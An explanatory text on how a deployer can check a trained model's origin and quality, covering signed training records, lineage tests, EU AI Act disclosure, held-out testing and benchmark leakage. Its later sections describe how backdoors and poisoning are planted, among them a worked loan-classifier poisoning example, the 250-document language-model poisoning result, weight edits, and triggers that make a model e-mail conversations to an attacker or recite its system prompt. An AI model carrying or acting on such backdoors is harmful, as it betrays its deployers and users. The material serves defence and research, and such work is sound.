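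### Records of the training

A trainer can also sign statements about how it made the model. The usual format is in-toto, in which each statement identifies a file by its hash and gives information about it. *OMS model signature and other attestations*, by the developer ralphbean, lists three statements that could accompany a model: the OMS signature, a record of the build steps in a format called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), and a bill of materials.

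SLSA comes from ordinary software, where a build turns source code into a finished program. For a model, the "build" is the training run. A record for the loan classifier might contain these entries:

| Entry | What the bank can confirm |
|---|---|
| Hash of the finished weights | The record refers to the file it received |
| Hash of the loan records | The contractor named the data file that the bank had sent |
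| Version of the training program | Nothing, unless the contractor hands over the program |
| Step size, number of passes, starting random numbers | Nothing, unless someone repeats the training |

Even the second entry does not prove that the contractor used the data, because a dishonest contractor can write down the right hash and train on something else.

How much the record is worth depends on who writes it. At the lowest SLSA level the contractor can write it alone, and the bank has only the contractor's word. At the second level the computing platform that runs the job writes and signs the record. At the third, the platform also has to keep its customers from forging records. The bank then relies on the platform's operator, who has less reason to lie about the loan classifier. But the platform records only which program it started and which files it supplied. It does not check whether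 the program skipped half the loans. (Special hardware can sign such a record itself, a method called attestation.)

A trainer who keeps the training data secret can still give the deployer a hash of it. The deployer learns nothing from the hash at first, but the trainer cannot later show an auditor a cleaner dataset instead, because its hash would be different.

A bill of materials for a language model lists what went into it, which can include the datasets, the model from which fine-tuning started and the software libraries. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for such lists, have fields for models and datasets. If a dataset turns out to contain poisoned text, a company with complete lists can search them for every affected model. The trainer's signature on the list shows who wrote it and that nobody has changed it since, but the deployer cannot tell from either one whether the trainer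 left something out.

Several industry groups want to make these records harder to tamper with. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) aims to build tamper-proof records for machine learning, and C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends a system for labelling photographs and videos to models and training datasets. But a record can also be wrong because an honest trainer made a mistake. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use, was trained on a text collection with the duplicates removed. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found strong evidence that it was trained on the version with duplicates. A signed bill of materials based on the documentation would have listed the wrong dataset.

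### Testing whether one model descends from another

Kuditipudi and colleagues found the error by testing the model itself. Similar tests can determine a model's lineage, meaning which earlier model, if any, its weights derive from.

In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) describe a startup that fine-tunes another company's model and claims to have trained its own from scratch. A bank that buys such a model may unknowingly break the original licence and miss security warnings. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models and European regulation, points out that nobody can recall weights after their release. If someone finds a flaw in a published model, every deployer has to work out whether its own model is derived from it.

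The publisher's name is not enough to show where a model's weights came from. According to public documentation, some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models started from the weights of Qwen models, which were developed by the Chinese company Alibaba. Cisco studied the Nemotron models and concludes in a summary of the work that calling a model "American" or "Chinese" can help identify the accountable developer but does not show that the model is technically independent.

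Some trainers plant a secret response in their models, in effect a harmless backdoor, so that they can recognise copies later. The following tests work even if the trainer hasn't done this.

#### Comparing the weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether two models were trained independently, for someone who has the weights of both. It relies on the order of the hidden units, the thousands of small calculations that make up a layer. Swapping two units together with their connections doesn't change the model's outputs, so what each unit ends up computing depends on the random numbers training started from. Two models with separate random starts would have similar units in the same positions only by chance, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights but leaves the units where they were.

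The null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to refute, is that the two sets of weights are statistically independent. This is the case if the two trainings started from separate random numbers, even if they used the same data. The test pairs each unit of the first model with a similar unit of the second so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Then it measures how well the pairing preserves the order, using Spearman's rank correlation:

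r = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in position) / (h(h² − 1)), where h is the number of units

If a layer has five units, each unit in a fine-tuned copy pairs with the unit of the same number, so all the differences are zero and r = 1. In an unrelated model, units 1 to 5 might pair with units 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4. The squared differences are then 4, 1, 4, 4 and 1, which sum to 14, so r = 1 − 84/120 = 0.3.

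The test gives a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this high if the models are independent. With five units, a perfect match has a probability of 1 in 120. A layer of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model has 11,008 units, and the test combines the results from 32 layers, so a copy gets an extremely small p-value.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models of this design and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. In the comparisons with Llama 2, the related models had p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, too small for the software to represent, while the unrelated ones had p-values between 0.16 and 0.88. The test even detected the link between Llama 2 and Llemma, a mathematics model derived from it through training on another 750 billion tokens. The user sets the rate of false alarms by choosing a p-value threshold. At 0.01, one independent pair in 100 will look related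 on average. This guarantee holds for any training data if the training method treats all hidden units alike, as the standard methods do.

Zhu and colleagues also applied the test to Miqu-70B, a model that an anonymous account published in January 2024. Users argued over whether it had leaked from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak and said the company had built the model by retraining Llama 2. Comparing Miqu with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 again gave a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. Two other models of the same size and design had p-values of 0.57 and 0.54.

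A cheat can defeat this version of the test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which does not affect the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second version. In many language models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights and multiplies their results. A shuffle that preserves the model's answers has to move both sets together, so the new test matches the two models' hidden units once using each set and checks whether the two matchings agree. It again separated all 69 related pairs of models from the 141 unrelated ones. It also recognised a fine-tuned Llama 2 after the researchers replaced any one of its 32 blocks of hidden units with a newly trained one.

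The second version has no mathematical guarantee on false alarms. In one comparison, two models started separately but trained on the same data got a score of 0.027, which would count as a match at the common 5% threshold. A much stricter threshold avoids this problem because related models score far lower.

The second version can also compare parts of models with different designs. Zhu and colleagues used it to work out which layers Meta had probably kept from Llama 3.1 8B when it made the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Neither version shows which of two related models came first, or whether both descend from a third. They also do not detect distillation, in which a trainer starts from random weights and teaches its model to imitate another model's outputs.

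#### Using the order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues' test works without the suspect model's weights, but the tester needs to know the order of the original model's training texts. Models retain recent texts better than earlier ones, so a suspect model that descends from the original should assign slightly higher probability to the later texts.

The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the original's randomly ordered training run. The tester takes a sample of the training texts, computes the probability the suspect model assigns to each, and calculates the rank correlation between these probabilities and the texts' positions in the training order. Some texts are easy for any model to predict, so the test works better if the tester first divides each probability by the probability an unrelated model assigns to the same text.

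The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but they become statistically significant with enough texts. For n texts, chance produces correlations of around 1/√n. With a million texts this is 0.001, so a correlation of 0.01 is ten times what chance typically produces.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo and got p-values of at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. The three weakest results for Pythia came from small models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting ordinary text. For pythia-2.8b-deduped, the model whose documentation was wrong, the p-value for the other dataset was 10⁻⁶⁰. The false-alarm rate is exact if the trainer shuffled its data.

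The main obstacle is that few trainers publish their data, let alone the order in which they used it. A company that keeps its data secret can run the test itself, but outsiders have to trust its report of the result. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that such a company disclose the order of only some of the texts, for example the Wikipedia articles.

#### Comparing the answers

Nikolić and colleagues' test needs only the models' answers, so the bank could use it on a service that doesn't release its weights. The tester gives the suspect model and its possible parent the same random prompts and counts how often both produce the same next token. Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the tester measures how often by repeating the comparison with control models that are definitely not the parent.

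Suppose the suspect agrees with its possible parent on 520 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control model on 410. The null hypothesis is that the true agreement with the parent is no higher than with the control. A standard test for comparing two proportions gives z = (0.52 − 0.41) / √(2 × 0.465 × 0.535 / 1,000) ≈ 4.9, where 0.465 is the average of the two proportions. Chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a million times. If the suspect had agreed with the parent on only 430 prompts, z would be 0.9 and the result would be inconclusive. The suspect has to agree more with the possible parent than with every control model, and the thresholds become stricter as the number of controls grows, to keep the overall risk of a chance result at 5%.

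That 5% is not the risk of a wrong accusation, because the test can correctly find two models similar when neither descends from the other. Two medical models, for example, may agree unusually often because they learned from the same textbooks. On two collections of models from Hugging Face, the test was right about 90–95% of the parents it named (its precision) and found 80–90% of the real parent–child pairs (its recall). Using more prompts improved recall but lowered precision, because the test began to pick up weak similarities unrelated to descent. In the larger collection, 383 of the 531 models were derived from others. If only a few of the models under test were derived, a larger share of the accusations would be wrong.

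Precision depends heavily on the choice of control models. With four chosen at random, it fell to 55% in one collection and below 10% in the other. Nikolić and colleagues did not test the method against a cheat who knows how it works and changes the model's answers to evade it.

This makes Zhu and colleagues' test the bank's best choice whenever it has both sets of weights. But the bank can't learn from a match what happened after the copying. If someone fine-tunes Llama to add a backdoor, the resulting model is as clearly a descendant of Llama as one fine-tuned for an honest purpose.

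### What the law requires trainers to disclose

Article 53 of the EU AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. It requires a model's provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the market, to give documentation to anyone who intends to build the model into an AI system. (The Act calls such a company a provider too, and uses "deployer" for whoever uses the finished system. A bank that builds its own assistant on someone else's model can be both.)

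Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, licence and technical requirements, the type and origin of the training data, and how the provider selected that data. The annex does not require hashes, signatures or evidence that the description is true, and the provider may protect its trade secrets.

Providers of open models do not have to supply this documentation if the licence lets people use, change and share the model freely, and the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model are public. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training Llama 3 8B took about a fourteenth of that.

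A licence that people commonly call open may not count as open under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 say that a licence doesn't qualify if it restricts use above a certain number of users. Llama 3's licence has such a restriction, since companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission from Meta.

The bank's fine-tuning service probably has no duties under Article 53. According to the same guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation of the original training. The service in the earlier example used about 1/1,500,000 of that computation. If the bank wants to know what the service did to the weights, the contract has to require the service to disclose it.

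The loan classifier is not a general-purpose model, so Article 53 does not apply to it. But the Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, a bank that uses the contractor's model in one will need a written agreement with the contractor about the information and technical access the bank needs.

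## What does a test on held-out data establish?

Even if the bank knows who made the weights, it still needs to check how good they are. The obvious way is to measure the model's accuracy on labelled examples that the bank has kept to itself. Under certain conditions, the score comes with a mathematical guarantee, regardless of who trained the model or how.

### How close measured accuracy is to true accuracy

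Suppose the bank keeps back 10,000 past loans and the classifier predicts 9,000 of the outcomes correctly. Its measured accuracy is 90%. The bank would like to know its true accuracy, the share it would get right among all the applications it could receive. Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963, limits how far apart the two can be. If the bank draws n examples independently and at random, then for any margin t:

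probability that measured and true accuracy differ by t or more ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

To get a margin of error, the bank sets the right-hand side equal to the risk it will accept, δ, and solves for t:

t = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

With 10,000 examples and a 5% risk, ln(2/0.05) is 3.69 and t = √(3.69/20,000) = 0.0136. With 95% confidence, the true accuracy is therefore within about 1.4 percentage points of 90%. Solving for n gives n = ln(2/δ) / (2t²). Getting within 1 point at 99% confidence therefore takes 5.30/0.0002, or about 26,500 examples.

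| Test examples | Margin at 95% confidence | Margin at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 points | 16.3 points |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 5.1 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 100,000 | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. The number of weights does not appear in the formula, so 10,000 examples measure the accuracy of a model with 8 billion weights as precisely as that of a model with four weights. The formula is conservative because it has to hold for any true accuracy. For a model that is right about 90% of the time, the usual bell-curve approximation gives a margin of only 0.6 points.

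The calculation is for a single model. If the bank tests 20 models on the same examples and buys the one with the best score, that score may be due to luck. To cover all 20 at once, the bank replaces 2/δ with 40/δ, which widens the margin from 1.4 to 1.8 points. It is a bigger problem if a contractor learns the score after every attempt and adjusts the model, because the test examples then gradually become training data.

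### How the guarantee fails

The guarantee holds only if the examples are a random sample, the trainer has not seen them, and they come from the conditions in which the deployer will use the model. The bank's loan file is not a random sample, even if nobody cheats. The bank knows who repaid only among the applicants it approved, so the file contains no outcomes for the kind of applicant the bank used to refuse.

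#### Test examples that leak into training

A contractor with access to the test records could deliver a lookup table that repeats the recorded outcomes. The table would score 100% on the test and be useless for new applicants. Language models can memorize some test answers by accident, because the standard tests, called benchmarks, are on the internet, where trainers collect their data.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a preprint from November, documents a severe case. It examines four base models, which are language models that have had the main training on large amounts of text but not the later training that turns them into assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and a question from a benchmark, and had to keep writing after its answer. Some of the models wrote out more questions from the same test, with the correct answers, none of which were in their input. The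 preprint counts a test example as leaked only if the model reproduces the complete question, any answer options and the reference answer.

By this measure, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. In one HumanEval problem, it copied a typo, "examble". The preprint then recalculates each model's average score on 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked example wrong.

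| Model | HumanEval problems reproduced | Average score | Average with leaked examples marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. Its adjusted score probably understates its ability, since it might have solved some of the leaked problems anyway. But the method misses any example that a model has learned from but does not recite word for word, so a model with a low figure in the second column may still have learned from leaked problems.

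Graders' rules can leak as well. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark for agents, is to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach. A hidden test checks that the four voices stay within ranges that the instructions do not mention. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* had Kimi-K3.1-Pro list its instructions, the list included all four ranges. An automatic judge found hidden requirements in the model's lists for 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for the older Kimi-K3. Some of these may be good guesses, but the older model's lists included them far less often.

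*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports how much a leak raised the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning on about 14,000 examples that included three copies of six benchmarks gave an average score of 53% on those benchmarks, compared with 42% after fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples. Fine-tuning on 1.2 million clean examples gave 61%, so the leak produced part of the gain that came from using far more clean data. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), even one copy of a mathematics benchmark in the main training data gave small models a lower error than the usual extrapolation predicts for any amount of computation on clean data. Later training on fresh data weakened the effect.

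The bank can avoid all this by testing on examples that did not exist during training, such as loans that customers finished repaying, or defaulted on, after the contractor delivered the weights. To test a language model, it can write questions based on its customers' messages, keep the questions unpublished and never send them to a service the trainer runs.

#### Changed conditions and rare groups

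Suppose the classifier is correct for 94% of salaried applicants and 74% of self-employed ones. If a fifth of the applicants in the test file are self-employed, the measured accuracy is 90%. In a new branch where half the applicants are self-employed, the same weights are 84% accurate. Testing on more records from the old branches, however many, would not have revealed this drop.

Language models can be sensitive to much smaller changes. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats an experiment that altered the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 84% of the originals and 68% of the altered versions, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 76% to 63%. Some of the drop could be because the altered tasks are harder, but a deployer's own tasks will also differ from the published ones.

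A model with good average accuracy can also be inaccurate for a small group. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 test records belong to applicants over 75. If the classifier were right about only half of them, instead of 90%, it would lose 20 correct answers, or 0.2 points of overall accuracy. The bank would not notice this unless it reported the group separately. With only 50 records, the margin for the group is 19 points, and the bank would need about 740 to reduce it to 5 points.

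### Was a better model available?

Even after a perfect test, a buyer faces a difficult decision, because the test doesn't show whether a better model was possible. In his lecture *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026), Jonathan Shafer of MIT imagines a seller who offers a model that predicts loan repayment with 80% accuracy for $1,000,000. An accuracy of 80% may be the best anyone can do if repayment depends largely on luck, but otherwise a competent trainer might have reached 95%.

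*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) examines whether the seller can prove that a model is close to the best of its kind when the buyer has too little data to train one. The paper calls this PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification.

Write L(h) for the loss of a model h, the share of cases it gets wrong, and L(H) for the lowest loss within a class of models H. The seller (the prover) and the buyer (the verifier) exchange messages, and both can draw examples from the same population. At the end the verifier either accepts a model or rejects. The class is PAC verifiable if there is a procedure that meets two requirements for every population, every tolerance ε and every risk δ:

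- **Completeness:** if the prover is honest, the verifier accepts a model with L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- **Soundness:** whatever a dishonest prover does, and however much computing power it has, the verifier either rejects or accepts a model that meets the same bound, again with probability at least 1 − δ.

The buyer can estimate L(h) with an ordinary test, but L(H) is harder to estimate because the buyer cannot test every model in the class. The prover can help by pointing to errors that no model in the class can avoid.

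Take the class of rules that approve everyone whose income is above some cut-off. The contractor proposes a cut-off of $40,000. Suppose 6% of all applicants earn less than that but would repay, and another 6% earn more but would default. The rule is wrong about both groups, so its loss is 12%. A higher cut-off would still refuse everyone in the first group, and a lower one would still approve everyone in the second. Every possible cut-off therefore has a loss of at least 6%, so the contractor's rule has at most twice the loss of the best one. The bank can check this by confirming the sizes of the two groups on a modest sample.

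Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues extend this to rules with d cut-offs, as if each of d branches had its own. Learning such a rule takes a number of examples proportional to d. To verify one, the bank tests whether the contractor's complete list of group sizes fits the bank's own sample, rather than measuring every group separately. This takes a number of examples proportional to only about √d. For 10,000 branches, verifying the rule therefore takes about a hundredth as many examples as learning it, before constants and logarithmic factors. The guarantee is weaker than in the definition above, since the accepted model's loss can be up to 2L(H) + ε.

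They also constructed a class for which they proved that verifying takes about as many examples as learning. In *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, Mutreja and Shafer (2022) then found a lower limit on the number of examples a verifier needs for any class. The limit depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs to which models in the class can assign every combination of labels. Learning takes on the order of d/ε² examples, and verifying takes at least on the order of √d/ε². The loan formula with three inputs and a constant has d = 4, so verifying would save the bank almost nothing, and it may as well train its own version for comparison.

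That limit allows for cases where two applicants have identical figures but one repays and the other defaults. If every input has one correct label, as when a model checks whether a form has a signature, the buyer can do better. It can ask the prover to label a set of inputs that includes some whose labels the buyer already knows, without revealing which. A prover who lies often will probably get one of these wrong. Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, show that in this setting a fixed number of labelled examples is enough for any class, provided the honest prover has unlimited time.

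Competition between sellers also helps. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) considers a buyer choosing between two models with the help of two provers, at least one of them honest. The buyer asks both provers for the correct answers to a random set of inputs. If they disagree, the buyer looks up one disputed answer itself and from then on believes the prover who was right. The buyer needs only one look-up, but it must be able to find the correct answer for a chosen input, which for a loan would mean lending the money and waiting to see whether it is repaid.

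All these procedures require the prover to take part. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) replaces the conversation with a certificate that the trainer publishes once. Many training methods use the data only to compute averages, such as the average correction to each weight. The certificate lists these averages, and each user checks them against a sample from its own population. Training four weights over 1,000 passes through the data, for example, produces 4,000 averages. The trainer fixes them all before the user draws its sample, so the user can check every one on the same examples. By Hoeffding's formula, checking each to within 0.01 (on a scale from 0 to 1) at 95% confidence takes about 60,000 examples, about three times as many as for a single average.

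A user who accepts the certificate knows that the model is about as good as one the same training method would have produced with data from the user's own population, but not that the method was a good one. The check also takes roughly as much computation as the training itself, so it suits a hospital or bank that lacks data but doesn't help a deployer of a large language model who lacks the computing power to train one. The other procedures cover fairly simple classes. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) recently added rules made of k separate rectangles, for example ranges of income and age, but the number of examples needed grows with k^(6/7), only slightly more slowly than k. For most models, the practical way to judge a price is still to compare the model's score with those of rival models and a simple one trained in-house.

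### Why random tests miss a trigger

Suppose the bank tests a language model on 10,000 random customer messages and none of the answers is harmful. If the model fails on a share p of messages, the probability of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn). This drops to 5% when pn is about 3. The bank can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n (the "rule of three"), which is 0.03% here. At a million messages a day, the model could still give up to 300 harmful answers daily.

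The rule applies to messages that arrive at random, but an attacker chooses messages deliberately. If a backdoor's trigger is three tokens in a row at the start of a message, and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000³ = 10¹⁵ possible triggers. Ten thousand tests with random tokens would have a 1 in 100 billion chance of including the right one. Trying every combination once, at a million tests per second, would take about 32 years, and a fourth token would make it take 100,000 times longer. Tests with real customer messages are even less likely to find the trigger if the attacker picks a combination that customers never write.

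PAC verification does not close this gap, because the loss it bounds is also an average. A model can be wrong on every input that contains the trigger and still satisfy L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε if such inputs are rare in the population. A deployer with the weights can search for triggers in more targeted ways than random testing, but the attacker already knows the trigger, as do customers of the loan contractor's "profile-cleaning" service, who know which digits to enter.

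## What can a trainer hide in the weights?

A contractor that wants to sell its "profile-cleaning" service can make the model recognise the secret digits by adding some false records to the training file and then training as usual. It does not have to work out the weights by hand.

### How training creates a backdoor

Suppose the contractor wants the classifier to approve every application for an amount ending in 417. The contractor copies the records of 1,000 borrowers who defaulted, changes the last three digits of each amount to 417 and changes each outcome to "repaid". It then mixes the copies with the bank's 100,000 genuine records and trains a neural network on the combined data.

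Training reduces the average loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are:

average loss = (sum of losses on genuine records + sum of losses on false records) / 101,000

The average is lowest if the network predicts both groups well. It can do this with a unit that outputs 1 when the amount ends in 417 and 0 otherwise. Let w be the weight that connects this unit to the final total, starting at 0.

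One false record has a total of −2, or a 12% chance of repayment. Its label is "repaid", so the error is 0.12 − 1 = −0.88. The correction is again the error times the input times the step size. The input here is 1, so w rises by 0.88 times the step size. The unit outputs 0 for nearly every genuine record, because hardly any real customer asks for $20,417. An output of 0 makes the correction to w zero however large the error is, so the genuine records almost never push w back down. Once w reaches 6, the same borrower has a total of 4 and a 98% "chance of repaying", while applications without the digits get the scores they would have had anyway.

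In practice, training also has to create the unit that recognises the digits, which it does through the same kind of correction. The bank's test file contains few or no amounts ending in 417, so the measured accuracy barely changes.

### BadNets: digits and traffic signs

Gu and colleagues described this attack in 2017 and first tried it on a standard set of handwritten digits. The network they trained without the attack read 99.5% of the test images correctly. The trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images.

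Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of making a network read one digit as another. On ordinary images, the backdoored networks' error rate was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a clean network, trained without a backdoor. On images with the bright pixel, they gave the attacker's answer more than 99.9% of the time. Another backdoor made the network read every digit as the next one up, and its error rate on ordinary images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the clean network. The attack worked even when the attacker's images made up only 10% of the training data. The researchers also found small pattern detectors inside the network that were dedicated to the trigger, much like the unit for 417.

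They then trained a network to find American traffic signs in photographs and sort them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The triggers were pictures about the size of a Post-it note.

| Trigger | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

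The backdoor also worked outside the dataset. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the stop sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

Many deployers retrain a downloaded model for their own purpose. To test whether this removes a backdoor, Gu and colleagues took a network whose backdoor made it misread any American sign with a yellow square on it. They replaced its last three layers and trained the new ones on clean images of Swedish signs.

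| Network retrained on Swedish signs | Ordinary signs | Signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| From the honest network | 72.7% correct | 70.2% correct |
| From the backdoored network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| From the backdoored network, trigger detectors amplified 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |

Retraining weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. The retraining left the earlier layers unchanged, as was common practice, and those layers contained the units that detect the trigger. A deployer comparing the first two networks on ordinary signs would have chosen the backdoored one.

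### How much poisoned text does a language model need?

A malicious trainer can use as many false examples as it likes. The number matters more in data poisoning, where the trainer is honest but an outsider has planted some of the training text. Outsiders have plenty of opportunity to do this because language models learn largely from public web pages. By one estimate, an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

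That estimate appears in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The others, which had 600 million or 2 billion parameters, received about 10 or 40.

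The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to learn to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. According to Anthropic, the evaluation used 300 clean text excerpts, each with and without the trigger.

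The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 is like choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by over 200 by the end of training.

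| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The loan example suggests why the extra clean text makes so little difference. Training on text without the trigger hardly changes the weights that respond to the trigger. This is only roughly true of a real language model, because each of its weights serves many purposes. When Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned model on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened.

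They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

It is less clear what 250 documents could do to a commercial model. Producing gibberish is one of the simplest behaviors to teach a model, and an attacker gains little from it. A backdoor that makes an agent steal data in certain situations may need more examples. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from the main training survives the further training that turns a model into an assistant. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, almost 60 times as many as the largest model in the study, so applying the result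 to models trained on that much data is an extrapolation.

### Altering a finished model

Someone who starts from published weights can plant a backdoor with far less effort. Digital Trends describes an experiment by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer who also works for the software security company Semgrep. After fine-tuning on ten poisoned examples, an open-weight model reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets attackers run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to corrupt than smaller ones.

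The security company ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, using a public dataset and a rented processor. Help Net Security reports that the altered model, running inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI, disclosed a project's credentials when its input contained the trigger. The bank's fine-tuning service could plant such a backdoor in the model it returns.

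An attacker can also add a backdoor without training the model. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes Lazarus, a method that changes the weights directly. Microsoft's researchers found neurons (units) that a model rarely uses and reprogrammed fewer than ten of them to detect a trigger and make the model output a command. In one example, a change of date made an agent download and run the attacker's code during a routine task. Anyone who can write to the bank's model storage could make such an edit, so models the bank trained itself are also exposed.

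Some newer designs have a separate component where a trainer can hide behaviour. Engram is a memory component that looks up short sequences of tokens in a large table of learned values. A gate controls how much of each value is added to the model's calculations, depending on the context. *BadEngram* (2026), a study by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe, plants a backdoor by changing only this component. In a controlled experiment, the change affected about 0.02% of the model's parameters. The backdoor worked on 96.6% of inputs with the trigger and activated on 0.1% of similar inputs without it, while accuracy on clean inputs was 99.6%. Restoring the original memory values reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0.32% or less, which confirms that the backdoor was in the memory component.

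The researchers also placed a backdoor only in the memory of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a released model. A lineage test that compares only the ordinary layers would show a perfect match with the original. Hashing every weight file would expose the change if the deployer has the original publisher's hashes.

### Triggers that look like normal use

A backdoor's trigger can be the length of the input rather than a strange word or a sticker. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes MetaBackdoor, an attack developed at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo that needs as few as 90 poisoned fine-tuning examples. The model behaves normally until the text it has received passes a certain length.

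In one demonstration, the model tried to e-mail the conversation to the attacker in 75% of trials once the conversation exceeded 700 tokens. A bank customer could reach that length by asking several questions. Another version made the model recite its system prompt, even when it had not seen that prompt in training. The attack still succeeded about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task.

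A length trigger defeats filters that look for suspicious words, but it comes up in ordinary use more often than a secret combination of tokens. The bank has a fair chance of noticing the hidden behavior if it tests its assistant with long conversations as well as single questions, and no chance if it uses only short questions.

Triggers can also be less exact than their designers intended. For research, the developers of Gaperon-8B, a published French-English model, planted a harmless trigger of three Latin words that makes the model switch from English to French. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, found that the trigger works 98.9% of the time. Four of the other five word orders work at least 96% of the time, and a complete reversal works 70% of the time. But even if every order worked, a random search for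 the three words would be at most six times easier, which hardly matters when there are 10¹⁵ combinations.

### Backdoors that wait for the deployer to change the model

A trainer can also make a backdoor depend on something the deployer will do later. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this for image classifiers that deployers adapt through visual prompt learning, in which the deployer leaves the weights unchanged and learns a border of pixels to put around every image. With the right border, a network trained to tell 1,000 kinds of object apart can do a different job, such as sorting satellite pictures. The deployer also chooses which old label stands for each new one.

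The attacker prepares the network as follows:

1. It learns a border on images similar to those the deployer will use, just as the deployer would.
2. It keeps this border fixed and fine-tunes the network on three groups of images. Images with the border and the trigger get false labels, images with the border alone get correct ones, and images from the original task keep their usual labels.
3. It repeats both steps with the altered network. Two rounds were enough, and took about 11.5 hours on one processor for a small network.

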